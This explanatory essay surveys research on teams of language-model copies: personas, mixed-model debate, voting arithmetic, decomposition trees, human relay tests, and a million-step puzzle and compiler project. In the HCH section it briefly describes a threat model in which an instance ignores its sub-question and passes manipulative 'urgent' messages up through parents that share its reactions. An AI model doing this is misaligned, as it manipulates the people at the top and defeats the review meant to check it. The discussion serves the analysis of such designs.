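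Roles can also make copies worse. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, gave personas to 23 open-weight models, most of them small, and tested whether more varied personas led to better debates. They drew on fifty unconventional personas, including a Zen master who speaks in koans. To measure the variety of a team of three, they took the model's own internal representations of the three descriptions, put the similarities in a matrix *S* and computed its determinant. If every pair has similarity *s*, this is

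$$\det S = (1-s)^2(1+2s)$$

which is 0.028 when *s* is 0.9 and 0.5 when *s* is 0.5. For each model they selected eleven teams, from the three most similar personas to the three most varied, and compared each team's debate with a debate between three copies without personas.

The most similar personas lowered accuracy the most, by 4.3 points on school mathematics, 4.2 on academic questions and 7.3 on common-sense questions. More varied personas recovered some of the loss, including 2.9 points on the academic questions. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that adopting any persona lowers a small model's accuracy, whether or not the other copies have different ones.

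They found that in the first round, before the copies had seen one another's answers, more varied personas did not make the copies disagree more often. A designer therefore can't assume that more varied personas will produce more varied answers. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that groups of experts from different fields produced less varied proposals than groups of first-year students.

Ordinary job titles may reduce accuracy less than a persona such as a Zen master, but Ferreira and colleagues did not run the full test with them. The penalty was smaller for more capable models. Llama 4 Scout, the largest in the set, did better with varied personas than with a vote of nine plain samples on academic questions (87 against 83 per cent) and common-sense questions (91 against 89), though slightly worse on school mathematics (94 against 96). Current leading models are far more capable than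 any of the 23 tested and may lose no accuracy.

*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) tested whether groups of people who disagreed more with each other were represented by personas that also disagreed more. The correlations were weak or negative for most models and tasks, which included ratings of websites, opinion questions and moral dilemmas. Adding 1,200 to 1,500 tokens of detail to each persona made little difference to how well its answers matched people's.

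Roles might also help copies divide up a task. Identical processors in a ring can't choose a leader until something tells them apart, and a role could do that for copies of a model. Without roles, telling each agent to consider what the others will do might not be enough. If all sixteen instances on the grid had expected the others to start at the centre, they might all have moved to the same second choice. With different roles, the same reasoning could lead them to different cells. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a statistical measure of how agents' behaviour at one time relates to later behaviour to distinguish coordination from mere sharing of information. Such coordination would be useful to a parent whose children must work on different parts of a task, even if each child remained just as likely to be wrong.

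### Mixing different models

Different models make somewhat different mistakes, but the evidence is divided on whether mixed groups are more accurate. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), Bertalanič and Fortuna combined five copies of one small model with five of another. The ten instances either debated or revised their own answers independently, and then voted. The last two columns of the table give the accuracy of ten copies of each model under the same procedure.

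| Team and questions | Procedure | Mixed team | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Llama, mathematics | Debate | 33.7% | 58.8% | 39.3% |
| | No contact | 35.0% | 61.0% | 41.0% |
| Qwen and Llama, academic | Debate | 48.3% | 60.7% | 45.0% |
| | No contact | 51.7% | 66.7% | 47.7% |
| Llama and Ministral, mathematics | Debate | 62.0% | 39.3% | 20.7% |
| | No contact | 50.0% | 41.0% | 48.3% |
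| Llama and Ministral, academic | Debate | 48.0% | 45.0% | 62.0% |
| | No contact | 54.5% | 47.7% | 65.3% |

The mixed team did worse than the better single-model team in six of the eight comparisons. In those six, it did worse than even the average of the two single-model teams.

Two of the six losses are doubtful, however. When the Qwen and Llama team first answered the mathematics questions, before any contact, at least one of its ten instances was right on only 19.3 per cent of them. The team included five Qwen copies, and a single Qwen copy was right 25.6 per cent of the time in the main experiment. Mixing models can't reduce the accuracy of answers that each instance gives alone, so the questions or the set-up probably differed. The other four losses are on academic questions. In the one large success, a team of Llama and Ministral debating mathematics beat the better single-model team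 by 22.7 points. Each mixed result comes from one run on 100 questions.

Ferreira and colleagues sorted 19 models into strong, middling and weak, and formed 80 teams of three different models. After debate, teams of three strong models averaged 93.7 per cent correct, teams of three middling models 87.0 per cent and teams of three weak models 75.6 per cent. Teams of two strong models and one weak model averaged 91.7 per cent. The models' ability clearly explains most of the differences between these teams. But every team was mixed, so a designer can't use the ranking to decide whether to replace a mixed team with three copies of its strongest member.

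Part of the apparent benefit of mixing models comes from collecting several answers to each question. Some teams of weak and middling models beat their best member's score by ten points or more, but the teams produced nine answers per question, while the member's score came from a single attempt. Copies of one model can also gain a lot from voting. In the same experiment, a small Llama model scored 46 per cent on school mathematics with one attempt and 85 per cent with a vote of nine.

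Weak members do particular harm when a group debates. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Mistral model, which alone answered 83, 56 and 34 per cent of academic questions correctly. On all three sets of questions, debate between three copies of the Llama model was 3.4 to 4.4 points less accurate than a simple vote. When the weaker Mistral model replaced one of the three, debate was 6.8 to 8.2 points less accurate than a vote. Group members often gave up right answers, most readily when no other member agreed with them. Instructing them to maximise a payoff for correct answers did not solve the problem. No mixed group clearly beat three copies of GPT-4o-mini on any set of questions. Similarly, none of Zhou and colleagues' mixed groups matched five copies of their strongest model.

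### Why the results disagree

The six-point gain that Yang and colleagues found is over the average of three models. A designer who could use the best of the three throughout would want to compare the mixed group with that model. The paper gives numbers for this comparison only for formal logic, where it reports that the mixed group beat the best single model by up to 14.3 points. But the groups were compared after debate, which badly hurt some single-model groups. Eight copies of the Qwen model with personas scored 50.0 per cent in a vote and 38.1 per cent after debating.

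When each group votes, the mixed group with personas scores between 1.6 points below and 4.0 points above the best single-model group with personas, depending on group size. Four points is five of the 126 questions. Without personas, the mixed group leads by 0 to 5.6 points. Mixing still helped a little on this benchmark, even compared with using only the best model, but far less than in the headline comparison.

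These three models were also unusually well matched. In votes of sixteen copies without personas, they scored 44, 43 and 42 per cent on formal logic, whereas the models that Wynn and colleagues combined differed by almost 50 points on academic questions. Simple arithmetic shows why such gaps matter. Suppose three models answer questions with two options and their errors are completely independent. If each is right 70 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right 78.4 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for three copies that always err together. If one is right 90 per cent of the time and the others 60 per cent, the majority is right only

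$$0.9(1-0.4^2) + 0.1(0.6^2) = 0.792$$

or 79.2 per cent of the time. The strong model would have done better alone, although the errors are as diverse as anyone could wish.

A better voting rule can prevent this loss. If the errors are independent and wrong answers are spread evenly over the other options, the best weight for a model with accuracy *p* on questions with *m* options is

$$w = \log\frac{p(m-1)}{1-p}$$

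In the example, the strong model gets a weight of 2.2 and the others 0.4 each, so the strong model's answer always wins and the group is right 90 per cent of the time. The weighting stops the weak members from doing harm, but they also add nothing. They could add something if there were more of them or if the gap between them and the strong model were smaller.

The right weight for a model's vote depends on the number of options. On questions with five options, a model that is right 40 per cent of the time does twice as well as chance and should get a weight of about 1. The two-option version of the formula would give it −0.4 and count its vote against the answer it chose. Ferreira and colleagues found that this mistake made votes less accurate than a plain majority. Weighting votes by each member's accuracy instead improved them by 0.3 points for teams of three models and 1.2 points for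 teams of two, where a weak member had a larger share of the vote. Setting such weights requires test questions with known answers, which a designer may not have for the questions a decomposition produces.

In the 80 mixed teams, a vote over nine independent answers was also about one point more accurate than three rounds of debate among the same models. A mixed group therefore looks worse in experiments that let its members talk than in those that only count their answers.

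Mixing seems most likely to help when a parent can check answers, since a wrong answer from a weak model then does no harm, but with a fixed number of instances, each weak model takes a place that another copy of the strong one could have filled. In the experiment by Bertalanič and Fortuna, when the instances had no contact, at least one of the ten final answers to an academic question was right 81 per cent of the time in the Qwen and Llama team, 85 per cent in the Llama and Ministral team, and between 88 and 89 per cent with ten copies of a single model. The questions had only four options, so varied guesses alone could often include the right one. Mixing might help more with a perfect checker on problems where lucky guesses are rare.

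## Decomposition trees: arguments, tests and working systems

In most of the experiments described so far, every instance worked on the same question. In a decomposition tree, the children of one parent have different questions and don't see each other's work, so they cannot all copy the same early solution. The designer also doesn't have to do anything extra to make their inputs differ. If one child looks up a company's revenue and another looks up its debts, it does no harm that they would have answered the same question the same way.

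The similarity between copies does its harm elsewhere in a tree, where questions are split and answers are combined. One instance decides how to split the question, and every instance below it works within that split. Suppose a parent has to explain why the cost of a bridge doubled and gives its children subquestions on materials, wages and design changes. If the real cause was a lawsuit, no subquestion will cover it. Another copy in the parent's place might well have split the question the same way. An instance with the same weights then combines the answers, and it may accept a mistake that it would have made itself.

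| | Peer network | Decomposition tree |
|---|---|---|
| What members work on | The same problem | Different sub-questions |
| Whose work they see | Their neighbours' | Their own children's answers |
| How possibilities get lost | Members copy a good early solution | The parent's split leaves them out |
| Where a shared weakness does harm | The group agrees on a wrong answer | Splitting, repeated attempts at one sub-question, and combining |

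### An example with three sub-questions

Suppose a parent splits a question into three sub-questions and needs the right answer to all of them. Each sub-question has a 10 per cent chance of falling in a blind spot that every instance shares, in which case every attempt at it fails. Otherwise, each attempt has an 80 per cent chance of being right. A single attempt is right 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of the time, and one attempt at each of the three sub-questions gets them all right 37 per cent of the time.

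Now let five instances vote on each sub-question. Outside a blind spot, at least three of the five are right 94.2 per cent of the time. The chance that the parent receives three right answers is

$$(0.9 \times 0.942)^3 \approx 0.61$$

If the instances were still right 72 per cent of the time but erred independently, a majority vote of five would be right 86.2 per cent of the time, and all three votes would be right 64 per cent of the time.

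| Attempts per sub-question | With shared blind spots | With independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 5 | 61% | 64% |
| 15 | 72% | 90% |
| Unlimited | 73% | 100% |

With five votes, the blind spots lower accuracy by only three percentage points, so a test with small groups could easily miss them. With fifteen votes, they lower it by eighteen points, and adding more copies barely helps because the limit is 0.9³, or 73 per cent. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that the parent splits the question wrongly, the limit falls to 66 per cent.

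The limit is low because copies share errors on the same sub-question. Errors shared across sub-questions do less harm, as in the earlier tree with 81 leaves. If a single 10 per cent blind spot covered all three sub-questions or none, five votes would give 75 per cent and unlimited votes 90 per cent.

Some systems are designed as if such blind spots did not exist. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system that splits a task into small actions and has several runs of a model vote on each. Its main analysis assumes that runs with different random seeds err independently, though it also covers the case where they don't. In the example, two attempts at a sub-question would both fail 7.8 per cent of the time (0.28²) if they were independent. The actual rate is 13.6 per cent, because a new seed does not remove a blind spot.

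### The dispute over human organisations

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that experience with human organisations is strong evidence against HCH, in which a person consults copies of the same person, and against similar proposals. Wentworth called the argument deliberately one-sided, a statement of intuitions and not a considered judgement. Wentworth wrote that large bureaucracies work badly, even though most people in them honestly try to help, because people are poor at dividing a new problem into parts that fit together. For example, a business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth would expect an owner who is also a legal expert to write a better contract than the two together.

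Wei Dai, who also writes on AI alignment, replied that the evidence could be irrelevant because HCH, unlike human organisations, has unlimited free labour and is made up of copies of one person, who share the same values. Dai pointed out that in economic models of firms and markets, inefficiencies arise because participants have different interests. Without that assumption, most of them would vanish.

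Wentworth gave differing interests much less weight than Dai did. The harder problem, in Wentworth's view, was getting the information needed to work out who contributed what and how much an action burdens somebody else. Wentworth had seen plenty of coordination problems while working at start-ups of about twenty people who broadly shared a goal. On free labour, Wentworth argued that organisations could already hire more coordinators if that solved the problem, yet few spend most of their budget on them. Wentworth conceded that managers might hire too few because coordinators would compete with them for influence.

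Another participant supported the point about information with an example from a shared house during the Covid-19 pandemic. The housemates had been spending hours each week negotiating rules. They then agreed that each person could do as they liked if they paid the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection. This saved a great deal of negotiation, even though everyone already trusted the others to be honest. The price was useful because people learned from it how much a risk mattered to the rest of the house.

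Dai accepted the example but argued that conflicting interests add a further difficulty, because they give people a reason to misstate their prices. Work that is only detailed and expensive may not matter in a tree where labour is free. Dai was sceptical of HCH too, but objected mainly to Wentworth's confidence that the human evidence settled the question.

In a related discussion, Wentworth argued that some work cannot be delegated, because someone who can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fraud also can't tell who is qualified to choose an expert for them. A critic answered that the person at the top need not split the question. They could give the whole question to many teams, which would try different approaches and criticise each other, and nearly all the labour in the tree could go into such checks. Wentworth replied that if nobody knows the right questions, nobody can tell that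 the teams have missed one.

Dai's reply is strong against the part of Wentworth's evidence that comes from office politics, because copies have no rival careers, but weaker against the part that comes from misunderstanding and missing knowledge. Copies lack the differences in knowledge that let one member of an organisation notice what another has overlooked. Free labour doesn't make up for that if all of it has the same blind spots, as the 73 per cent limit in the example shows.

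Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued that working out a careful procedure for cooperation takes the same effort whether ten copies will follow it or a million, whereas every new member of a human organisation has to learn it. Wentworth accepted that this is an advantage of copies. But Shah also thought it would be hard to explain a solution even to a copy of himself who did not already know it.

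Wentworth also pointed out that an instance far down the tree might ignore its sub-question and return an urgent message for the person at the top. Parents pass on what persuades them, so in a very large tree the messages that reach the top may be the most persuasive ones, whether or not they are true. Using copies of one model would make this worse, because their reactions would be more alike. A message that each of four parents in a row had an even chance of stopping would get through about 6 per cent of the time if their reactions were independent, but half the time if all four reacted in the same way.

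### Tests with people

Wentworth also cited a 2018 experiment in which people wrote programs in relay. *Solving math problems by relay* reports that each person spent ten minutes on a problem and then handed over notes and code to someone who had not seen the earlier work. The groups solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One participant sometimes received a ten-page document with no clear next step, and in a few cases needed the full ten minutes just to read. Participants made progress more easily when earlier ones had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

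One of the people behind the experiment thought it showed little about the larger question, because the choice of problems, the teams or the software could have caused the difficulty. A relay is also a chain rather than a tree. But a participant told Wentworth that groups often succeeded because one person, usually the same one, ignored the document and solved the whole problem alone. This matters for copies because a relay of them would have no exceptional member to do that, though it would have no unusually weak members either.

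Ought (2020), the research organisation behind the relay, later tested a structure closer to a tree. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with sub-claims, and each sub-claim with short quotations from the review. A second expert added opposing quotations. The judges had not read the review, and each judgement covered a single step, such as whether some quotations supported a sub-claim. Ought counted the main claim as true only if every step passed.

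Across 49 claims and 2,722 judgements, this method classified 69 per cent of the claims correctly. Accuracy was 65 per cent when judges saw the main claim with quotations but no sub-claims, and 55 per cent when they saw only the main claim. Ought chose the best scoring rule for each version after seeing the results, so these figures are optimistic. Other rules gave between 55 and 67 per cent for the full trees. The data are also too few to show that the extra level of sub-claims helped.

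Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, and the best scoring rule used this disagreement. It took almost the lowest judgement on each step and rejected the claim if that was below 23 per cent on any step, so a single doubtful judge could be enough to reject a claim. If the judges were copies of one model, the lowest judgement might be close to all the others, and extra judges would then add little. The results would be less erratic, but the tree would lose the occasional judge who doubts a step that the others accept.

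Other mistakes came from the decomposition itself. Under a middling scoring rule, nine false claims passed, and in eight of them the judges had not noticed that necessary evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. Quotations referring to the characters as "kids" and "brats" seemed to support it. The rest of the review made clear that they were older, but no short quotation showed this well. Judges with different backgrounds did not solve the problem, and copies probably would not either, since they would all lack the same context. A parent can avoid this kind of mistake only by passing down more of the text or by letting a child ask for it.

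### Comparing ways to organise instances

Early tests with language models showed that splitting a problem into steps helps, but its main drawback is that each additional step is another chance to fail. In EleutherAI's *Factored cognition*, the 2020 model GPT-3 did far better on nested arithmetic problems at every depth when it worked in steps than when it answered directly. It solved 66 per cent of the simplest problems in steps and 15 per cent directly. With two more levels of nesting, the figures fell to 17 and 2 per cent.

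Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made a much broader comparison, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of practical task. They ran one model at a time in each of five arrangements. In the *centralised* arrangement, an orchestrator divides the task and reviews the results, so it is a tree with one level. *Decentralised* agents all exchange messages with one another, as in a fully connected peer network. *Independent* agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. The other two arrangements were a single agent and a hybrid of the first two. The table gives average success rates for four of the five, some calculated from the reported percentage changes.

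| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Software repair | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Planning in a game | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

On a sixth task, working at a computer's command line, the centralised arrangement reached 28 per cent and a single agent 34 per cent.

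The task mattered more than the choice of multi-agent arrangement. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news about a merger while another studied official filings and a third considered the effects on operations. None needed the others' results to begin. In the game, which required making objects from blocks, a single agent could look up a recipe, place the blocks and finish in three turns. The centralised system gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. The first two jobs were unnecessary and used up effort that the system needed for the crafting.

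Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. The models they tested are now more than a year old. Current models would probably exceed that rate on several of these tasks, so splitting them may help less than it did, though it may now help with harder tasks.

The comparison only weakly supports the idea that a parent improves results by catching its children's mistakes. Kim and colleagues report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 with independent agents, 7.8 with decentralised ones and 4.4 with centralised ones, but these figures estimate the extra computation caused by coordination failures, not the number of wrong answers. The groups failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. In their statistical model, the larger figures also did not help to predict success after controlling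 for other features of coordination.

The distinction matters because others have reused the numbers. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites them beside a theorem about how much likelier a group is to fail than one agent. If *n* sub-tasks must all succeed and each fails independently with probability *p*, the ratio is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p} \le n$$

Kim and colleagues used at most four agents, so by this theorem the ratio could not exceed 4, and the factor of 17.2 must measure something else. The theorem also assumes that a central agent detects errors at a steady rate, but a parent that shares its children's blind spots would detect some kinds of error often and others hardly ever.

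### A million steps with one model

When a task splits cleanly, voting among copies of a model can be extremely reliable. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each instance of a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the resulting position.

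For every move, the system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. If each vote is right with probability *p*, the votes are independent and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins a race to a lead of *k* votes with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Suppose *p* is 99.9 per cent. Without voting, a run of a million moves would almost certainly contain an error. With a lead of three votes, the system would make about one error in a billion moves and finish the puzzle correctly 99.9 per cent of the time. In the actual run, it made no errors.

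However, the votes were not fully independent. If all moves had been equally hard, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. Meyerson and colleagues found many more such moves when they accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Roughly 10 per cent of answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong. Discarding answers that were long or badly formatted made double errors rarer, because length and bad formatting were signs that an instance's reasoning had gone wrong.

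Move 10,241 needed 18 votes, far more than any other. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and one list began with 14 and ended with 2. Some instances misread disk 14 as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. The correct move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. The published examples include two wrong answers that made the same mistake but gave different new positions, one with disk 13 at the bottom of the peg and the other with it at the top. Votes had to match exactly, so these counted as separate answers. If the instances that misread the list had all written the same position, their mistake would have been harder to outvote.

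Even on this move, the right answer's lead kept growing as Meyerson and colleagues drew more votes. The run therefore had hard moves but no blind spot like the one in the three-question example, where the model would be wrong however many copies voted. A single blind spot would have spoiled the whole solution. Blind spots were unlikely in this puzzle because every prompt contained a procedure that leaves only one correct move. For tasks where errors are more strongly linked, Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models.

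A person had also decided in advance how to split the puzzle. In a smaller experiment on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues left this to the model. Some instances proposed ways to split a problem, others voted on them, and the system repeated this for each part. It solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95 per cent of those with six-digit numbers. Voting protects against one instance's unlucky choice of split, but not against a bad split that most copies would prefer.

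### Sixteen instances writing a compiler

Most practical projects do not come with a known decomposition. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, describes how sixteen instances of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. Over two weeks, and for just under $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile Linux for three types of processor.

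The project was not a pure tree, because it had no orchestrator and all the instances could see the shared code. But each instance was supposed to work on a different part of the task, and Carlini had to find ways to keep them from working on the same part. An instance claimed a job by adding a file with the job's name to a shared folder. If two instances tried to claim the same job, the version control software accepted the first claim and forced the second instance to choose again. The order of the claims broke the tie between copies, much as distinct labels let identical processors choose a leader.

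This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each instance could work on a different one. It stopped working when the instances began to compile the Linux kernel. All sixteen hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes, so for a while they achieved no more than one instance would have. They duplicated work because they all faced the same failure. Carlini does not suggest that they had settled on a bad solution by copying each other.

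Carlini separated the instances by changing the test each one ran. The new test compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest, which was most of them, with GCC, an established compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault lay somewhere in that selection, and the instance could narrow it down by handing more files back to GCC. Different selections contained different bugs. If ten files each trigger a different bug, and each instance's selection includes exactly one of those files, two instances face the same bug only one time in ten.

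For this, the instances needed different evidence and a reliable outside check, not different personalities or a higher temperature. Carlini used the same idea for routine tests, where each instance ran its own fixed random sample. Each instance could therefore notice when it had broken something, while the team still covered all the files.

Dividing the kernel by file also hid some faults. Certain pairs of files worked when the new compiler compiled either one alone but failed when it compiled both. The instances had to search for such pairs separately. A decomposition tree has the same problem whenever the error is in how two answers fit together, because neither child's answer is wrong on its own.

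Carlini also assigned roles, with one instance removing duplicated code, another criticising the design, and others working on speed or documentation. Most of the personas in the earlier experiments, by contrast, described the instances differently but gave them the same job. Carlini did not run the project without roles, so their effect is unknown.

Towards the end, new features and fixes still frequently broke existing features, a problem Carlini could not fully overcome. Simon Willison reports that the compiler designer Chris Lattner reviewed the result and found it closer to a competent textbook implementation than to an experimental research compiler. This may simply be because the assignment asked for a compiler compatible with GCC. But sending sixteen copies to different bugs also gave them no reason to consider different designs.
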